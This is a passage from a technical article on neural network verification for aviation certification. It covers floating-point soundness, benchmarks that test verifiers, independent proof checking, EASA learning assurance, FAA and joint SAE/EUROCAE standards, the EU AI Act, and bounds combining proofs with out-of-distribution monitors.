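None of the computers tested set off the hardest trigger, though another computer might. All these failures require someone to tamper with the network. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it is mainly a risk for proofs with a very narrow margin. Wide input domains make rounding errors larger, because floating-point numbers lie further apart as their values grow. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.0000001 near 1 and by about 0.00006 near 1,000.

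VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit. If a query declares its numbers as "real", like the one above, the verifier is allowed to ignore rounding, and the user accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network. If it declares 32-bit numbers instead, the query is about the network with rounding.

### Checking the verifiers

One way to test a verifier is to give it queries with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered every query correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual gradient searches rarely find them. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 queries and got the other one wrong. The penalty for that error put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no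 mistakes. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies the same idea to rounding. Its NeuroCodeBench 2.0 collection contains 912 pieces of C code with known answers, from single activation functions to whole networks. A verifier has to analyse the program that will run, including its floating-point arithmetic. alabsystems' *ny*, an early-stage verifier, instead tracks rounding errors in its own calculations. This prevents those errors from invalidating the proof, but does not by itself cover a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order.

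Tests like these can expose an unsound tool, but passing them doesn't show that its next answer will be right. A stronger check is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can examine. The verifier Marabou can do this, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for its proofs. The method relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, x − 2 ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 add up to −1 ≥ 0. Marabou supplies the weights for each combination of ReLU phases that it rules out, and the checker only has to compute the sums and confirm that no combination is missing.

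Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would settle cases like ACT's 200 answers on the vision transformers. They would close the gap that Szász and colleagues found only if they also modelled the rounding and the order of operations on the deployed computer.

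## What aviation rules and AI standards ask for

Before a new aircraft system enters service, its maker must convince an aviation authority that it is safe. A verifier's proof could be part of the evidence, but no European or US aviation rule requires formal verification of a neural network or accepts such a proof as sufficient by itself. Europe's rules for machine learning in aviation are still proposals, and the authorities have mostly described what the evidence must show rather than how to produce it.

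### Learning assurance

Makers of conventional aviation software follow a process called development assurance. Engineers write requirements, divide them into smaller ones, and trace each to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can't trace requirements through a trained network in this way because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, therefore considers the existing framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a counterpart called learning assurance, which also covers the data and the training.

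EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe them as follows:

1. Derive requirements for the network from those for the whole system.
2. Collect and label data for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate architectures, the performance measures and the strategy for selecting a model.
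4. Train the candidates and select one.
5. Evaluate the selected network on the test data, including its failures.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Confirm independently that the data met the requirements and that the engineers used them correctly.

Conventional system tests then complete the process. A verifier could contribute at step 5, but the proof would also have to hold after step 6. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the move to the operational computer. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold there.

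The process also depends on stating the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) derives the ODD from a description of how people will use the system and a breakdown of its functions. For an aircraft that steers by camera, the operational domain might be a dry runway in daylight, and the ODD of the vision network might add limits on brightness, camera angle and distance from the centreline.

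An operational design domain (ODD) written in terms of physical quantities is close to a verifier's precondition if the network takes those same quantities as inputs, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks do. If the inputs are pixels, someone must first describe the images that the stated conditions can produce.

### What EASA expects the evidence to show

EASA set out its first objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and EASA describes the paper as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It lists "ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" as one of the challenges.

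In September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that authorities in Asia and the Pacific could put to applicants. Several bear directly on verification:

- What are the boundaries of the system's intended operational domain, and what should nobody use it for?
- Does the validation evidence cover "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions"?
- How has the applicant verified that the model meets "generalisation and robustness properties"?
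- How will the operator detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment?

Generalisation means performing well on new inputs from the conditions the network was designed for, and the usual evidence for it is statistical. If a network makes no mistakes on n test inputs drawn independently from those conditions, its true error rate under them is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence, or 0.046% for 10,000 inputs.

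For large aeroplanes, the usual target for a failure with catastrophic effects is less than one in a billion flight hours. If each test represented one flight hour, engineers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system meets this target. Even for failures with "major" effects, where the usual target is one in 100,000 hours, they would need 460,000 hours, or 52 years. Butler and Finelli objected to testing conventional software because it would take too long in the same way, and this is one reason to look for evidence other than tests.

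EASA uses "robustness" more broadly than researchers who verify networks on small perturbations of images. According to Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues in *MLEAP*, the term covers edge cases, outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs. They add that an image can change at several levels, from single pixels to objects and whole scenes. A local robustness certificate usually covers only pixel-level changes.

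### The joint studies

MLEAP, short for Machine Learning Application Approval, was a two-year research project for EASA. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out and reported in May 2024. They studied how to show that data are complete and representative, that a model generalises, and that it is robust. Their three test cases were a system that transcribes air traffic control instructions, one that finds damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

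Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. Every method they tested required expert judgement, and none could isolate even a subset of these factors. The methods could handle the short rows of numbers in ACAS Xu and, to some extent, images, but gave no helpful results on numerical representations of speech. This affects verification because an ODD may contain conditions that the data barely represent. A proof over the whole ODD covers these conditions, but a test set drawn from the same data probably does not.

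They also warn against misreading generalisation bounds, which are theoretical limits on how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data. Some bounds based on the size of a network's weights rise as the network generalises better, so a network with a lower bound may generalise worse than one with a higher bound.

The study most closely related to verifiers is ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), published by EASA and Collins Aerospace in 2023. ForMuLA examines how formal methods could help applicants meet EASA's objectives, using the example of a network that predicts remaining useful life, like those Collins contributed to the verifier competition.

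CoDANN II, whose example is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, treats OOD inputs mainly as something to monitor during operation. Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the intended distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data", so they discuss OOD detection in the safety assessment, alongside uncertainty estimates and the tracking software that combines detections over time.

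CoDANN II and MLEAP both carry disclaimers that they don't commit EASA to accepting any method, so an applicant can't cite a successful experiment in either as an approved way of meeting a requirement.

### Why authorities ask for both performance and monitoring

Test results apply to the distribution that produced the test data, so they don't bound the network's errors on inputs from outside it. A monitor can detect such inputs, but detecting them doesn't show that the network works on the inputs the monitor accepts.

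A simple bound makes the relationship clearer. Let e be the network's highest plausible error rate inside its intended distribution, s the share of operational inputs that come from outside, and m the share of those outside inputs that the monitor misses. In the worst case the network is wrong on every outside input. The share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong output is then at most

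(1 − s)e + sm.

Suppose e is 0.1% and s is 1%.

| Outside inputs that the monitor misses | Upper bound on accepted errors |
|---|---|
| 100% (no monitor) | 1.10% |
| 25% | 0.35% |
| 5% | 0.15% |

Without a monitor, the rare inputs from outside the distribution account for most of the bound. But even a perfect monitor would help little if e were high, since 99% of the inputs come from inside the distribution. Nobody knows s in advance, and engineers estimate m on specific sets of unfamiliar inputs, which may not resemble those the system receives in use.

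When a monitor raises an alarm, the system also needs a fallback, such as a pilot, a simpler controller or a second sensor. Providing one becomes harder as systems gain autonomy. The third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) proposed in June 2026, adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is there to take over, the fallback has to be automatic, and engineers have to show that it works too.

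### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. They contain detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, guidance, and "acceptable means of compliance", methods an authority has agreed in advance to accept. EASA says it aims to create a framework that would allow "potential seamless deployment of AI in other aviation domains". The comment period closed on 10 March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September.

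The first proposal is general, and a second is supposed to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled further AI consultations for the first and last quarters of the year, but as of 2 December EASA's public consultation list showed no AI proposal open for comment. The proposals on its lists for the year concern aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes. EASA also consults selected groups privately, so the work may be further along than the public lists show.

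The third issue of the concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds AI based on explicit logic and reinforcement learning, which was the method used to train the Cartpole and Aurora controllers. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

If the rules' final acceptable means of compliance included a proof over the ODD, applicants would have an agreed way to use one. Otherwise, they would have to argue for it case by case. Werner noted in 2026 that EASA's framework leaves the choice of tools and processes open. This allows formal methods, but applicants can't know in advance how much a proof will count.

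### The US approach and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a more gradual approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It plans to work within the existing aviation framework, use industry standards where possible and learn from lower-risk applications first. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. An UNSAT result applies to one set of weights, so the proof would no longer hold for a system that changed its weights in flight.

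US researchers have also explored a way to approve systems without prescribing each development step. The applicant argues for three "Overarching Properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

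A verifier can help with correctness, but it relies on a given definition of correct behaviour. The violations of ACAS Xu's rule 2, for example, exposed a fault in the rule, which is a question of intent. Innocuity is close to EASA's concern about unintended behaviour, and a verifier can search for such behaviour only after someone has described it.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic could use. It is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, and it covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. The version they presented in August 2025 was a seventh draft, still subject to ballots and an open consultation (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

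The first issue covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and that don't change after training. That would exclude controllers like those for Cartpole and Aurora. It also goes only up to development assurance level C, on a scale from A (the strictest) to E. Level C normally applies to functions whose failure would have major but not catastrophic effects. The first issue would therefore not cover networks whose failure alone could cause the loss of an aircraft, the case in which the limits of testing are most severe.

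### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It can help an engineer state a property and the domain over which that property should hold, but it doesn't specify which property or domain is adequate for an aircraft. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

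The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their environment, and backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article also requires measures against attacks such as inputs designed to mislead a model. It doesn't mention formal verification or set a numerical level of robustness.

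These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. IntuitionLabs gives the latest dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The August 2028 date matters less for aircraft because Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Article 108 of the Act amends EU aviation law so that aviation's own rules will reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. NPA 2025-07 responds to those requirements. An aircraft maker's obligations will depend on when aviation rules based on the Act's requirements take effect.

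According to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the Digital Omnibus similarly took AI safety components in machinery out of the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani note that manufacturers can follow the Act's standards in the meantime, but object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 24029-2, because an engineer can follow it perfectly without meeting any legal requirement if no law refers to the result.

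### What each kind of evidence could support

The table matches four kinds of evidence from earlier sections with the expectations above. EASA has not published this mapping.

| Evidence | Expectation it could support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A property proved over the ODD | The network performs its intended function throughout its domain | Evidence that the property is the right one, that the inputs are accurate and that the whole system is safe |
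| A local robustness certificate | The output is stable under small disturbances | Evidence that the output is correct, and cover for larger changes and for inputs between the balls |
| A certified OOD detector | The system notices inputs outside its domain | Cover beyond small balls around known images, and an acceptable rate of false alarms |
| Selection by disagreement | The engineers had a sound reason for choosing this network | Any limit on the chosen network's error |

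A property proved over the ODD is the strongest of the four because it holds for every input in the domain, however rare. There is a precedent in conventional software, where DO-333, a supplement to the main aviation standard, has described since 2011 how formal analysis can replace some tests. An applicant could make a similar case for a network with a few physical inputs. However, the proof would cover only the behaviour that the property describes, and the ten rules for ACAS Xu leave most encounters unchecked.

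The authority would also have to trust the verifier. In EASA's view, an AI-based tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone independently verifies all of the output. Aviation applies similar reasoning to conventional software tools. This reasoning would favour verifiers that produce proofs for a separate program to check, as Marabou does. The authority could then concentrate on the small checker instead of a large verifier that changes every year.

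A local certificate covers only inputs close to one point, but engineers can combine certificates with sampling to estimate robustness on future inputs. In Kaulen's measurements, α,β-CROWN certified the correct label for 66.0% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255. With 99% confidence, it could certify at least 64.5% of all images from the same distribution (own calculation, using Hoeffding's inequality). This bound holds only for that distribution, so it supports claims of robustness inside the ODD but not outside it.

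Even a certified OOD detector may not meet the demand for monitoring, because unfamiliar inputs are not the same as inputs outside the ODD. The detector may reject an unfamiliar input that lies inside the ODD, like the rare European traffic sign in the first section, or accept a familiar-looking image from conditions outside it. Engineers would therefore have to test the detector against the ODD's written limits as well as against collections of unfamiliar images.

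Selection by disagreement fits step 3 of the learning assurance process, where the engineers decide how to choose among trained networks. It has one modest statistical advantage, which is that pairwise disagreement thresholds don't use the test set. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate generalisation guarantees unless engineers control it carefully. If they pick the best of 16 networks by test results, the upper limit on the error of a network with no test failures rises from 4.6/n to about 7.4/n, because it has to hold for all 16 at once (own calculation). Choosing a network by disagreement and then testing only that one keeps the limit at 4.6/n.

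An expert could also work out the right answer for inputs on which two networks disagree, and add those cases to the training data or the tests. Belkacem and colleagues likewise recommend using trained models to find weaknesses in a data set. An authority would probably find using disagreements this way easier to accept than the Karenina hypothesis, because it doesn't assume that networks are right when they agree.

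### Verifying a deliberately widened domain

Authorities ask for performance inside the operational design domain (ODD) and detection of departures from it. Some inputs are already outside the ODD, but the monitor hasn't yet detected them. A proof over a domain somewhat wider than the ODD can cover these inputs.

For example, the two-neuron network from the first section outputs x for x between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything higher. Suppose its task is to copy x with an error of at most 0.1, and its ODD is [0, 1]. A verifier can prove this requirement on any domain up to [0, 1.1], and beyond that it finds a counterexample. Suppose also that a monitor reads x from a separate sensor that may be wrong by up to 0.05, and rejects readings above 1. The monitor can accept a true value as high as 1.05, which the proof on [0, 1.1] covers. If the sensor could be wrong by up to 0.2, the monitor could accept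 a true value of 1.2, where the network's error is 0.2. The engineers would then have to reject readings above 0.9 or improve the sensor.

A delay in monitoring creates the same kind of gap. The ACAS Xu networks have an operating range of 60,760 feet, and the distance between two aircraft can change by up to 2,400 feet per second. If a monitor checked the distance once per second, the networks could receive distances up to 63,160 feet before the monitor reacted. A proof for the operating range alone would not cover those inputs.

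A wider proof lowers the earlier bound. Suppose again that 1% of inputs come from outside the intended distribution, and that a proof covers the ODD and four-fifths of those outside inputs. That leaves 0.2% of all inputs uncovered. If the monitor misses a quarter of them, the system accepts outputs that violate the proved property on at most 0.05% of inputs. This limit applies only to the proved property, but it doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed within the covered set.

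The difficulty is deciding what counts as correct in the extra zone. The designers promise nothing there, so demanding full performance may be unreasonable. A weaker property could be enough, such as a limit on how far a steering command may change before the monitor reacts. For a camera, the engineers would also need a model of images just outside the ODD, such as those taken in fog slightly thicker than the stated limit, and the proof would depend on that model.
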